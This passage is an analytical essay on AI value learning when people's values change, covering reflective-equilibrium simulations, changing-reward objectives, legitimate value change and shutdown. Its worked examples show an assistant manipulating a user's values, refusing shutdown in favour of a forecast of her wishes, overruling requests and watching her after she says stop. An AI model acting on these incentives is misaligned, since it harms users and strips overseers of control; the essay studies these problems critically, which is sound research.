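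Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed list of sentences on some topic and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The combination gets a score with three parts:

- account: how closely the theory's implications match her commitments
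- systematicity: how much the theory implies with how few principles
- faithfulness: how well her commitments preserve the ones she started with

In the worked examples, these parts have weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The person first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score. She then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score, and she repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always stops, because no step can lower the score and the list allows only a finite number of combinations.

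Their examples use abstract symbols, but one of them fits Alice's thinking about meat. Suppose she starts with the five judgements in the table. Two rival principles for explaining them are that it is wrong to kill animals for food, and that the only wrong anyone can do to an animal is to cause it needless pain. Neither fits all five.

| Alice's starting judgement | If she settles on the pain principle | If she settles on the killing principle |
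|---|---|---|
| Hunting deer for food is wrong | Has no view | Keeps it |
| Killing a calf painlessly for food is wrong | Rejects it | Keeps it |
| Factory farming is wrong | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Killing a hen painlessly for food is acceptable | Keeps it | Rejects it |
| Beating a dog is wrong | Keeps it | Has no view |

On one run, Alice first adopts the pain principle and a separate rule against hunting deer. She gives up her judgement about the calf, which conflicts with the pain principle. Then she drops the rule about deer, because a theory with one principle scores higher than one with two. Finally she drops the judgement about deer, which her theory no longer supports. But at the first step, the killing principle and a separate rule against beating dogs would have scored just as well. The two final states have equal scores, and which one she reaches depends on a random choice.

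If Alice had started out thinking it was wrong to kill the hen, there would be no tie, and the killing principle would be the only best result. So whether her reflection has one end point or two can depend on a single starting judgement.

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. The process reached a best-scoring state in 95 percent of them, and in 75 percent of those the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a full equilibrium. In another 500 simulations, with the commitments from their four worked examples and random weights, the figures were 88 and 65 percent. Overall, about 71 percent of runs in the first set and 57 percent in the second ended in full equilibrium. Some runs fall short because each step improves only the theory or only the commitments.

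These figures measure whether a person does well by a standard that includes her own starting point, not whether people with different starting points would agree. The proof that she always stops also depends on a fixed list of cases and principles. If she could keep thinking of new ones, as people do, the number of combinations would have no limit and the proof would no longer apply.

### Whether separate thinkers reach the same place

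Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, asked whether people who each reach equilibrium would all reach the same one. Their simulated agents classify cases, each described by a string of yes-or-no features. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the rule.

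Each agent considers the cases one at a time and has intuitions about some of them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or move the central case. An agent never reverses an earlier verdict, and it no longer has an intuition about a postponed case when that case comes up again. These restrictions guarantee that every agent settles.

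Two agents with the same rule and the same intuition can both follow the method correctly and still reach very different rules in a single step. Suppose cases have four yes-or-no features, and both agents accept any case that differs from YYYN on at most one of them. They then meet NYYY, which differs on two, but feel they should accept it. Moving the central case to either NYYN or YYYY would work, but the two resulting rules disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases.

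With five features, there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting the two in which the agent accepts everything or rejects everything. Two agents who settled at random would match about once in 128 tries. In simulations with groups of ten, Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that the whole group came to share an equilibrium only when the agents had a great deal in common, such as their starting rule, their intuitions, the order of the cases and their way of handling conflicts. Agreement was more likely, but not guaranteed, when everyone's intuitions clustered around one necessary feature.

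These ten agents can also stand for ten ways Alice's own reflection might go, in which case the result supports Carlsmith's point about order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people should find agreement no easier, because the simplifications make it easy for each agent to settle. This doesn't quite follow. A rule against reversing earlier verdicts helps an agent settle, but it also makes early accidents permanent, and agents who could reconsider might return to agreement. The agents also never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that interaction explains much of the agreement that real communities reach, and Yudkowsky's proposal includes interaction, since it refers to people growing up together.

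### Settling too early

Even if Alice's reflection stops, it may not have led her to good values. According to the forum post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, reflection ends when a person's morality is consistent and she no longer wants to change it, so she is judging her morality by its own standards. Her original values helped start the process but are not part of the test for ending it.

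The post argues that errors make this worse. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile respect for traditional cultures with respect for individual freedom. This is difficult, but she could avoid the difficulty by abandoning one of the two, and she would then have little reason to take it up again. If each step of her thinking carries a 1 percent chance of such a shortcut, there is a 63 percent chance that she will have lost one of the values for good after 100 steps. If she also had a 9 percent chance at each step of recovering a lost value, one would be missing only about a tenth of the time in the long run.

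Alice's judgement about the dog is a small example. When she settles on the killing principle, she stops believing that beating a dog is wrong, because her theory does not mention it and the weights favour a tidy theory. No further step brings the judgement back. A commenter on the forum post proposes that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality simpler overall. That rule would have preserved Alice's judgement, but it would also block some improvements, such as replacing separate moral rules for different races with one rule for everyone.

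### Arguments for and against a final state

Many people who expect values to converge start from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If there are moral facts, reflection is a kind of inquiry, and people who correct their errors should come to agree more, as mathematicians do when they check one another's proofs. The history of slavery and segregation seems to support this, since people now widely condemn practices that once seemed normal.

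The comparison with mathematics is also the weak point, because mathematicians agree on how to test a proof, while the only agreed way to test a moral principle is against other moral judgements. Moral progress is hard to use as evidence because any path of change would look like an improvement to the people it produced. It would be stronger evidence if societies that had little contact with one another reached the same conclusions.

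Realism does not guarantee convergence either. In a reply to a commenter, Carlsmith distinguishes a version of realism in which everyone's idealised attitudes arrive at the truth from one in which they may not. And even if it is a fact that cruelty is wrong, there may be no fact about whether Alice should prefer the coast to the mountains or one career to another. A learner that helps with her daily life will spend most of its time on questions like these.

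The opposing view is that values have no final state because they are adaptations to circumstances. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on the forum post that no society has reached a fixed set of ultimate values. He expects values to keep changing as long as people and their surroundings do. He suspects that AI theorists look for an end point because they are used to describing people with utility functions, which represent preferences as fixed.

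This account describes history well, but defenders of an end point are concerned with what people would do with full information and time to think. History doesn't show this, because past societies changed while their knowledge and surroundings were also changing. The panel studies suggest that most adults' attitudes stay close to a settled level, but that may be because people seldom meet an argument that would move them.

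Neither side has evidence that settles the matter. The safest guess is probably that reflection tends to converge on some questions and remain open on others. In the example about meat, Alice condemns factory farming at both of her possible end points.

### A single end point

If every route of reflection leads Alice to the same final values, her changing values won't keep Rob from converging. Her present opinions are only indirect evidence of those final values, and her responses to new arguments may be better evidence. Once its estimate settles, Rob has no reason to ask her anything unless she values being asked. The problem of fully updated deference then applies in full.

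In this case, Rob also has nothing to gain by steering where Alice ends up, since she would reach the same values whatever order she heard the arguments in. But Rob may see no point in serving what she wants in the meantime. And if its method of extrapolating is wrong, Alice can't correct it by pointing to the values she would end up with, because she hasn't reached them yet. Yudkowsky's advice to distrust distant extrapolations is a partial safeguard, because following it would make Rob rely more on conclusions that Alice would accept if Rob explained them to her.

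### Several end points

Suppose Rob's model of Alice is as good as possible, and it gives her a 60 percent chance of settling on the pain principle and a 40 percent chance of settling on the killing principle. Rob can buy her a long, nonrefundable membership in a farm that kills its hens painlessly. The membership is worth 10 points if she settles on the pain principle and −10 if she settles on the killing principle. Waiting until she has made up her mind subtracts 1 point.

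| What Rob does | Expected value by the end point that Alice reaches |
|---|---|
| Buys the membership now | 2 |
| Waits, and buys only if she settles on the pain principle | 5 |
| Makes sure that she meets the argument for the pain principle first, then buys | 10 |

If the designers told Rob to serve the average of Alice's possible end points, it would buy now and finish learning before she had finished thinking. If Rob's target is the end point she actually reaches, waiting is better than buying now, and Rob has a reason to keep consulting her until she decides. This matches Yudkowsky's instruction to leave options open. But if the order of arguments settles the outcome, the last row is better still, so Rob has a stronger reason to make the choice for her than to wait for it.

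The designers could remove the second reason by forbidding Rob to influence her reflection, or by making Rob's target the end point she would have reached without its influence. Either way, Rob doesn't have to wait on every question. Both of her end points condemn factory farming, so Rob can stop buying eggs from caged hens now and leave the question of the painless farm to her.

Rob may also be unsure whether she could reach more than one end point. If she could reach only the pain principle, waiting scores 1 point less than buying now. If she could reach either end point, waiting scores 3 points more. Without the option to steer, Rob should wait if it thinks the chance that she could reach either one is above one in four.

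### Endless revision

If Alice would keep revising her values no matter how long she thought, "what she would value once she had finished" describes nothing. A program built to compute those final values might still produce an answer, but the answer would depend on when the program stopped. Yudkowsky would want the AI to report failure instead.

Designers could set a cutoff and have Rob learn, for example, the values Alice would hold after ten years of reflection. Rob could then converge, but Carlsmith's regress applies because there is no reason to choose ten years over eleven. Rob would also stop asking Alice about her values while they were still changing.

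Alternatively, they could aim Rob at her present values. The moving-target argument is then strongest if she revises her values endlessly and Rob can't foresee the changes. Rob has no reason to choose a final set of values for her, since any set would go out of date. But serving her present values still gives it an incentive to steer her.

Sotala suggests considering how people would like their values to change, instead of what they would like their final values to be. Alice may be happy for her friends, her reading and her own experience to change her values, but not for advertising to do so, or for an assistant to change them to make its own job easier. Rob could learn these preferences and use them to decide when to leave her alone. They may last longer than her opinions about meat or travel, but she can revise them too.

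## Which of a person's changing values the learner should serve

Suppose Alice has health problems and asks Rob, her AI assistant, to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for fast food. A few months later she tells Rob to forget all that and order her a burger. Carroll and colleagues use a case like this to introduce the problem of changing rewards. If Rob is trying to learn what Alice valued when she gave the first instruction, it has nothing more to learn and should refuse. If it is trying to learn what she values now, her new request is important evidence and it should order the burger. Both learners have the same evidence, but only the first has converged. Whether changing values keep a learner from converging therefore depends on which of those values it is trying to learn.

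More evidence will not settle which of Alice's values should decide about the burger. Rob might know exactly what she valued in spring, what she values today and how she will feel at sixty, and still not know which to follow. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every set of values that the person could come to hold. If one policy is best by all of them, Rob can follow it without choosing among them.

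### Derek's ambition

The example of Derek, a would-be poet, shows how much depends on which values the learner serves. His initial values favour a poet's life. He isn't pursuing one, but his AI assistant could encourage him to. Once he is living that life, he scores each step of it at −10 by his new values.

Suppose that each step is a year, that a year as a poet is worth 10 by the standard of his ambition, and that a year in his old life is worth 0 by either standard. If the AI encourages him this year, he will be a poet next year and will dislike it. If the encouragement then stops, he will return to his old life the year after, and his ambition will return too.

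| What the AI does over ten years | Scored by the ambition he starts with | Scored by what he values each year | Scored by what he values at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourages him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him every year | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourages him for nine years, then stops | 90 | −90 | 90 |

An AI that serves Derek's first values makes him a poet and keeps him one. An AI that serves the values he holds at the time leaves him alone. The last row shows the best policy that Carroll and colleagues find for serving his final values. For nine years, the AI's encouragement keeps him in a life he dislikes. It stops just before the end, so that his old ambition returns and he looks back with approval. If the AI made a new ten-year plan every year, it would never reach the last year of any plan, so it would encourage him for as long as it ran.

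Under the present-aim theory, which Parfit discusses, a person should be guided by the aims he has now and need not give special weight to later ones. On that view, Derek is not irrational to become a poet, since people often accept unhappiness for something they think worth doing. But an AI that keeps encouraging him once he wants to give up is harder to defend. Carroll and colleagues consider encouraging Derek undesirable, but allow that readers may disagree.

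### Four times at which to take a person's values

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which differ mainly in when they take the person's values.

Real-time reward, which scores each step by the values the person holds at that step, gives the right result for Derek but leads the AI to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. It can also lead the AI to do something that a person opposes both before and after her values change. In another example, a woman scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence changes her scores to 25 and 20, so she still prefers being left alone. The AI influences her anyway, because doing so for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 185 points, while leaving her alone for all ten earns 50.

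Final reward scores every step by the values the person ends up with. This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But it ignores the objections of the person's earlier selves, which gives the AI even more freedom to change the person. Under final reward, the AI gains by converting Bob even in a one-step plan.

Initial reward scores everything by the values the AI first recorded. It can keep a person's values fixed or, as with Derek, push them away from those first recorded. Still, Alice's request about fast food shows why someone might want it. She made the request because she expected to be tempted, and an assistant that always served her present wishes could not help her resist.

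Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid freezing the person's values. It scores each step by the values she might have held at that step if the AI had never acted, weighted by their probabilities. This lets her develop as she would have anyway, but the AI no longer tries to help her develop better than that. It also gives the wrong result for Derek. Without the AI, he would have kept his ambition to be a poet and never acted on it, so the AI scores the poet's life by that ambition and encourages him to pursue it.

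### Objectives that restrict the learner

Constrained real-time reward uses the same sum as real-time reward, but it allows only policies under which each path the person's values could take is exactly as likely as it would have been without the AI. This rules out converting Bob, but in most of the examples it also rules out every policy except doing nothing.

Myopic reward scores each step separately by the values the person holds then. It can lead an AI to serve clickbait, and it can also lead to harm for Derek. Carroll and colleagues list it as leading the AI to encourage him, because his unhappiness comes only after the step in which the AI acts.

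It is also hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site always recommends whatever it predicts will produce the longest viewing session, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, the site will end up recommending what a long-term planner would.

### One privileged set of values, or all of them

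With privileged reward, designers pick one set of values as the correct one and score everything by it, as in Yudkowsky's proposal to serve idealised values. One difficulty is that someone has to pick. Another is that even if they pick well, serving a person's values can make the person lose them. If the designers decided that Derek's ambition was his true self, for example, the AI would make him a poet and he would lose the ambition.

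Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective, ParetoUD, which uses every set of values the person could reach instead of choosing one. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if, under each of those sets, it scores at least as high as the AI doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy scores at least as high under every set and higher under at least one.

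Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. He would prefer whichever career he ended up in, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage him towards either. Unlike real-time reward, this objective never has to compare the strength of one self's feelings with another's. But if any self Taylor could turn into objects to a change, the AI may not encourage it. And when both careers are allowed, the AI chooses between them, so it decides which Taylor there will be.

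The table shows what each objective leads to for the original Bob, a tired Diana, Derek, and a reader who does not yet distrust clickbait. The AI plans more than two steps ahead under every objective except myopic reward.

| Objective | Convert Bob and nudge Diana? | Encourage Derek? | Serve clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
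| Initial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Privileged | Depends on the values chosen | Depends on the values chosen | Depends on the values chosen |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Bob and Diana share a column because their cases have identical numbers, so every formula gives the same result for both. The two objectives with "no" in every column avoid all the harm, but they would also leave Diana on the sofa.

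### Which of these learners would stop asking

Carroll and colleagues assume the AI already knows every set of values a person could have and how each leads to the next. They do not consider whether an AI that had to learn this would ever finish, so the answers here are inferences from their formulas.

A learner that serves Alice's initial reward stops learning once it knows what she valued at the start. The same is true of privileged reward if the chosen values are fixed, although Rob might need a very long time to work them out.

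With natural shifts reward, the target keeps changing, but Alice's answers become worse evidence about it as Rob influences her more. Rob would remain unsure about the target but have less and less reason to ask her, because it could learn more by studying similar people who have no assistant.

A final-reward learner queries Alice about her current values only because they are evidence of her final ones. If it can change her so that she ends up approving of everything, it no longer needs that evidence.

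Real-time reward does give Rob a lasting reason to ask, as the moving-target argument requires, but it also rewards Rob for producing the changes.

A myopic learner, which considers only its current decision, asks too few questions. Suppose asking a question subtracts 1 point, and the answer would improve this decision and the next nine by 0.3 points each. The answer is worth 3 points, but the myopic learner counts only 0.3 and doesn't ask.

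A question can change the values of the person who answers it, which is a problem for constrained real-time reward. That objective otherwise looks ideal for the argument, since it counts Alice's present values and forbids Rob to steer them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how people form preferences while being asked about them. In a well-known experiment, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same. If one of Rob's questions could make Alice reconsider the coast, a constraint that allows no influence at all forbids that question. A designer would have to exempt questions from the constraint and then decide which ones are harmless.

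Under ParetoUD, Rob has to know how Alice's possible future selves would score its actions. Alice can say what she thinks now, but she can't reliably say what she would think after her values changed. Rob would keep collecting evidence until it knew the full range of her possible selves, which it could finish learning because that range is fixed. Until then it would mostly do nothing, which is at least safe.

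### Judging a change by how it came about

If the scores can't separate Diana from Bob, the learner needs another way to tell them apart. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, looks at the process by which a person's values change. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when discussing governments, to describe how something came about rather than whether the result is good.

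Ammann's examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people see a moral difference between these two cases, and it can't lie in the love of jazz, which they share. Ammann suggests that it lies in how far the person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In the third example, Finley gets hooked on jazz because a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley did not set out to love jazz either, and the system's owner was after profit. Ammann counts this case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she accepts that self-determination can't fully explain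 what makes a change legitimate.

The criterion may be too strict, since people often take on the values of new friends and colleagues without deciding to, and few of us mind. Ammann also grants that it would forbid some good changes, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button without asking them. She would accept that loss to avoid worse ones.

The criterion may also be too lax. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him one percent more like a murderer. Each pill also makes the next one easier to accept, so he could end up with terrible values through steps he chose freely.

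This second objection matters more for an AI. After the first exposure, Bob can stop reading conspiracy theories whenever he likes, but he no longer wants to. Being able to stop protects a person only while she still has the values that would make her stop. A learner that can choose what Alice reads could make every change to her values small and voluntary, so that she never refuses one. The criterion would therefore have to cover the whole sequence of changes, and Alice would need to know where it was leading before she started.

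On Ammann's view, a learner that could change a person's values should not use certain means, even if she would be glad of the result. It also should not simply keep her as she is. Daniel's assistant would be wrong to steer him away from concerts because it had recorded that jazz bored him. The view also gives the learner a reason to ask her whether she wants a change that is under way to continue, which has little to do with estimating her values. The learner could have good reason to ask even if it could predict her answer, because her control over the process is part of what makes the change acceptable.

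### Weighting past and future selves

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers how people should make their own decisions. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his view, a person should choose by a weighted average of what her different selves value.

In Derek's case, let w be the weight on his ambition and 1 − w the weight on his dislike of the poet's life. Encouraging him every year then scores 90w − 90(1 − w), which is positive when w is more than one half. For Bob, let w be the weight on his original self. Ten steps of exposure then score 1000 − 2000w, and ten steps of being left alone score 1100w − 1000. Exposure scores higher unless w is above about 0.65, so the learner would convert Bob with equal weights or even with a weight of 0.6 on his original self.

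Weights can distinguish cases that the eight formulas can't, because they add information about how a person regards the self she might become. Diana may be tired now and still care a lot about what she will think after a run. If she gives her energetic self half the weight, ten steps of nudging score 0 and ten steps of being left alone score −450, so on balance she wants the nudges. Bob's scores are the same before weighting, but he may give no weight to the conspiracy theorist he could become, and then he wants to be left alone. This seems to me the most useful idea among these proposals, because Rob could ask Alice for her weights.

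Carroll and colleagues raise two problems. The first is that a person's values may already include her view of her future selves. Bob's −100 for conspiracy theories may reflect how little he wants to become someone who enjoys them, in which case a separate weight would count the same attitude twice.

The second is that the weights can change too. Suppose Derek gives his ambition a weight of 0.6 when he isn't a poet and 0.3 when he is. An AI that follows his current weights encourages him in the first year, stops in the second because he wants to quit, starts again in the third, and so on. He spends five of the ten years as a poet. By his first weights this scores 10, whereas staying a poet would have scored 18. By his later weights it scores −20, whereas never starting would have scored 0. By either set of weights, Derek would have done better if the AI had followed that set throughout.

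In 2019 L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed a related test for when one person may nudge another. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that it left them better off. Bob is delighted after his conversion, so it passes. In 2022 Pettigrew proposed that people must approve both before and after, and Bob's conversion fails that test. Pettigrew meant approval by the weighted average, so a tired Diana who cares about her later self can approve of a nudge that she doesn't feel like getting. ParetoUD extends the idea to long sequences of actions, but it uses each self's unweighted view, so it doesn't nudge Diana.

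A learner that used Pettigrew's method could change a person's values if the person's weights favoured the change, so it would gain by shifting the weights. For example, an assistant could persuade Bob to be more open-minded about the people he might become, then convert him with his consent.

### Governing how values change

Kanwal and Tran argue that since AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, the influence itself should be what designers govern. They describe a person's preferences as having four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The AI tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that meet certain constraints on how her preferences develop. They formalise four of these and state the fifth in words:

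- inner coherence: the conflict between her layers, added up over time, stays below a limit, as when someone takes on so much work to support her family that she neglects them
- reflective endorsement: at the end, she would not much prefer some readily available change to the course that events took
- bounded influence: her expected preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline, with a cap on the shift at each step and a budget for the total
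- epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind her preferences do not grow on average
- empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open

Unlike the eight formulas, these constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Bob would endorse his conversion afterwards, but if the conspiracy theories are false, his factual errors would grow, so the AI is not allowed to convert him. Diana learns nothing false from a nudge and approves of it later, so whether she gets one depends on the influence limits. A plan that keeps Derek a poet for nine years and then releases him in time for his ambition to return by the end would pass reflective endorsement. The inner coherence constraint might rule out that plan, because his daily wants conflict with his ambition throughout.

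One weakness of bounded influence, as Kanwal and Tran write it, is that it compares only average preferences. If Rob tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower Alice's liking for the coast by 5 points, the average shift would be zero and the constraint would allow it. The constrained objective of Carroll and colleagues would not allow it, because it compares all the probabilities.

The budget also adds up the shift at every step, so a lasting change uses more of it than a brief one. A half-point shift uses 10 points if it lasts 20 months and 20 points if it lasts 40. An assistant that taught someone to love music would eventually exceed any fixed budget because she kept loving it. A different baseline might help, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that for education it could be what a human tutor would have done. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for people whose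 preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction.

They criticise ParetoUD for recommending inaction so often, and their own proposal avoids this by letting the AI cause some change. This requires settings that they leave open, including the limits, the baseline and the way to measure how far a preference has moved. They say that each of these reflects a judgement about values as well as facts.

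Under this scheme, a learner such as Rob would probably keep asking questions for a long time, because it can't observe Alice's preferences and beliefs directly and its uncertainty about them pushes it to keep her options open. The scheme also needs limits on how much Rob may influence her. If designers fix the limits in advance, they have to judge how much influence is too much for people they have never met. If Rob learns the limits from Alice, it could also change how much she is willing to be changed.

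## Whether a learner that keeps asking also keeps deferring

Suppose Alice's values change all her life in ways Rob cannot foresee, and the designers have somehow kept Rob from steering them. Rob then never converges, but this does not remove the worry behind the moving-target argument, which is that an AI will stop letting people overrule it. A learner that always seeks more evidence about people might still refuse to let them decide anything.

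### Watching, questioning, deferring and accepting shutdown

So far, "asking" has meant getting evidence from people in any way, including watching them. This section distinguishes between these ways because each leaves Alice with a different amount of control.

| What Rob does | Example | What Alice controls |
|---|---|---|
| Watches | Looks through her holiday photos | Nothing |
| Questions | Asks whether she still likes the coast | What she tells Rob |
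| Defers | Proposes a trip and drops it if she refuses | That trip |
| Accepts shutdown | Stops when she switches it off | Whether Rob acts at all |

Under the moving-target argument, Rob has a lasting reason to collect evidence, which it can do by watching Alice. In the tracking example, the calculation is the same whether Rob's monthly evidence is Alice's answer or an equally reliable guess from her expression in a photo. If questions annoy her, Rob should prefer the photos, and it can keep looking at them after she has told it to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* avoids this by making the human's decision about the switch the robot's only source of information.

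Changing values can even give Rob more reason to refuse shutdown. If Alice's values were fixed, Rob could leave notes on what it had learned for her next assistant, but if her values keep changing, the notes go out of date. In the tracking example, proposing a trip with an expected value of zero gained about 0.64 points, so Rob would lose about 77 points by being off for ten years of monthly proposals.

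*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent with any unfinished goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because fewer goals remain attainable afterward. Keeping up with Alice's values is such a goal, since Rob would never finish it. The paper notes that the theorems behind this incentive concern averages over many possible goals, so they show that the incentive is typical, not that every goal produces it.

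### Overruling a present wish for a forecast one

Suppose Alice is furious with Rob for ruining a holiday and wants to switch it off for good. Rob's help is worth −3 points to her this month, while having it off is worth zero. Rob expects her anger to fade, and the value of its help to move a tenth of the remaining way back to its usual 5 points each month. Its help would be worth having again after five months and would total about 46 points over two years, measured by what she values in each month. If Rob's objective is to maximize that total, it should refuse to shut down, and it can truthfully say that it is serving her.

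A shutdown would be better for Alice if she could switch Rob on again whenever she liked. She could leave Rob off for the five bad months, then switch it on again and get about 54 points. So Rob should accept shutdown if it is at least 86 percent sure that she would switch it on again at the right time. A pause gives Rob much less reason to resist than a permanent shutdown does, but its cooperation still depends on its forecast of what she will do.

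A request to shut down should also change Rob's forecast. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that such a request is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially when people can express how worried they are. If Alice's request makes Rob think there is a 1 percent chance that staying on would do harm worth 5,000 points, Rob should switch off. This is a good reply to the example, but it fails if the learner is misspecified and gives such harm no probability, because the learner will then attribute even the most desperate request to something else, such as a bad mood.

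When the possible loss is large, Rob doesn't need good forecasts about a person to overrule them. Suppose Alice asks Rob to delete all her photos of a former partner, which is worth 2 points if she never misses them and −30 if she does. Rob should refuse if the chance of regret is above one in sixteen, and it could estimate that chance roughly from how often other people regret such requests. So the evidence that language models are poor at predicting which individuals will change their minds offers less protection against being overruled than it seems to.

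It is also hard to check whether Rob was right. If Alice is glad two years later that Rob refused to switch off, she may have recovered from her anger, or two more years with Rob may have changed her. Her gratitude alone doesn't distinguish an honest forecast from successful manipulation.

### Why changing values favour reversible acts

The best argument that changing values make a learner safer is that they give it a reason to avoid acts it can't undo. For example, nobody needs to delete the photos this year, and Rob could lock them away instead.

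Suppose Alice wants a patio where an old oak stands. The patio is worth 2 points to her this year and 4 points over the years after that. There is a 30 percent chance that she will come to love the tree by next year. If she does, keeping it would be worth 10 points over those later years, and the patio would be worth nothing. Nobody can foresee whether she will.

| What Rob does | If she still wants the patio (70%) | If she comes to love the oak (30%) | Average |
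|---|---|---|---|
| Fells the oak now | 6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Keeps the oak for good | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Waits a year, then does what she wants | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |

Waiting loses the 2 points that the patio would be worth this year but gains 10 points if her values change, so it is worthwhile when the chance of change is above one in five. If Rob could foresee whether they would change, it would have no reason to wait and would fell the tree or keep it straight away. Waiting therefore has this benefit only as long as her values drift in ways Rob can't foresee.

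Irreversible acts are also an exception to the rule that a learner checks only close calls. In the tracking example, Rob had almost no reason to ask Alice about a trip it expected to be worth 8 points. Suppose Rob is instead considering a change to her house that will last twenty years and is worth 8 points to her today. If her liking for it takes random monthly steps with a variance of 1, there is about a 30 percent chance that she will dislike the change by the end. With the much slower drift that the panel studies suggest, the chance is about 4 percent. Either risk could justify caution if the possible regret were large, even though Rob is nearly certain what she wants now. But if something pulls her values back to a settled level, the risk stays small.

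Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, built this kind of caution into an agent by rewarding it for staying able to do an unknown second task after its current one. This works better than penalising all acts that cannot be undone, which treats breaking an egg the same as setting fire to the kitchen. In one small simulated world, every route to the goal required an irreversible act. An agent with the simple penalty pushed a box into a corner, where it could never be moved again, while the agent with the future-task reward took a longer route that left the box movable.

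### Keeping options open without leaving people in charge

In the oak example, waiting is worth 5.8 points only if either Alice or Rob makes the right choice next year. Suppose Alice would express her wishes wrongly one time in ten, perhaps out of politeness to a keen builder, while Rob could infer them correctly 95 percent of the time by watching her. A wrong choice next year is worth nothing, so waiting is worth about 5.2 points if Alice decides and about 5.5 if Rob does. Rob therefore has a reason to keep the oak for now, but also to make next year's decision itself instead of deferring to Alice.

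The conflict is sharper if Alice wants to fell the oak today. The average result is 4.8 points if Rob lets her and 5.8 if he hides the saw, so a learner that adds up her values over time would stop her. Yet she may not be making a mistake, since people need not give much weight to what a later, tree-loving self would want.

Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt, and a person eats it if it reaches the end. Eating is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for future tasks took a longer route to its goal to move the dish off the belt. An agent without that reward left the dish on the belt.

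Their remedy is to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent then gets no credit for keeping open options that would have closed anyway. The person would have eaten the sushi by default, so the agent leaves it there, and Rob would leave Alice to fell her own oak. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness. They leave open how to choose the default. Doing nothing may itself change a great deal when an assistant has managed someone's garden for ten years.

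Designers could also reward the agent for keeping other people's options open instead of its own, as *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes. This would weaken the agent's reason to resist shutdown, since Rob's future abilities would matter only through what they let Alice do. But people often want to give up options. Someone who marries, sells a house or cuts down a tree has fewer choices afterwards, and an agent that simply counted options would try to prevent these decisions.

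Alice's ability to switch Rob off is also an option, and disabling the switch may be irreversible. Rob has a reason to keep the switch working if Alice is likely to notice something about her changing values, or about Rob's mistakes, that Rob would miss. That reason weakens as Rob comes to trust its own judgement more than hers.

### Answers that the learner does not want or does not trust

Neth gives two reasons why uncertainty may not make an AI defer. One is that the AI might not value information. Good's theorem that an agent should never avoid free information holds only for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. Designers may want agents that pay special attention to bad outcomes, as many people do, and such agents can have reason to avoid free information.

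In an invented example, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like a hotel, which is worth 5 points if she likes it and −10 if she doesn't. If Rob asks, half the time she will be enthusiastic, which happens only if she would like it. Otherwise she will hesitate, leaving an 80 percent chance that she would like it. To be cautious, Rob scores each plan by taking its worst outcome and adding any possible improvement multiplied by the square of that improvement's probability.

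- Booking without asking scores −10 + 0.9² × 15 = 2.15.
- Booking after she hesitates would score −10 + 0.8² × 15 = −0.4, so Rob would drop the idea.
- Asking first therefore gives a half chance of 5 points and otherwise nothing, which scores 0.5² × 5 = 1.25.

Rob books without asking because it expects her hesitation to make it too cautious. An agent that maximised expected utility would still book if she hesitated, so asking would do it no harm.

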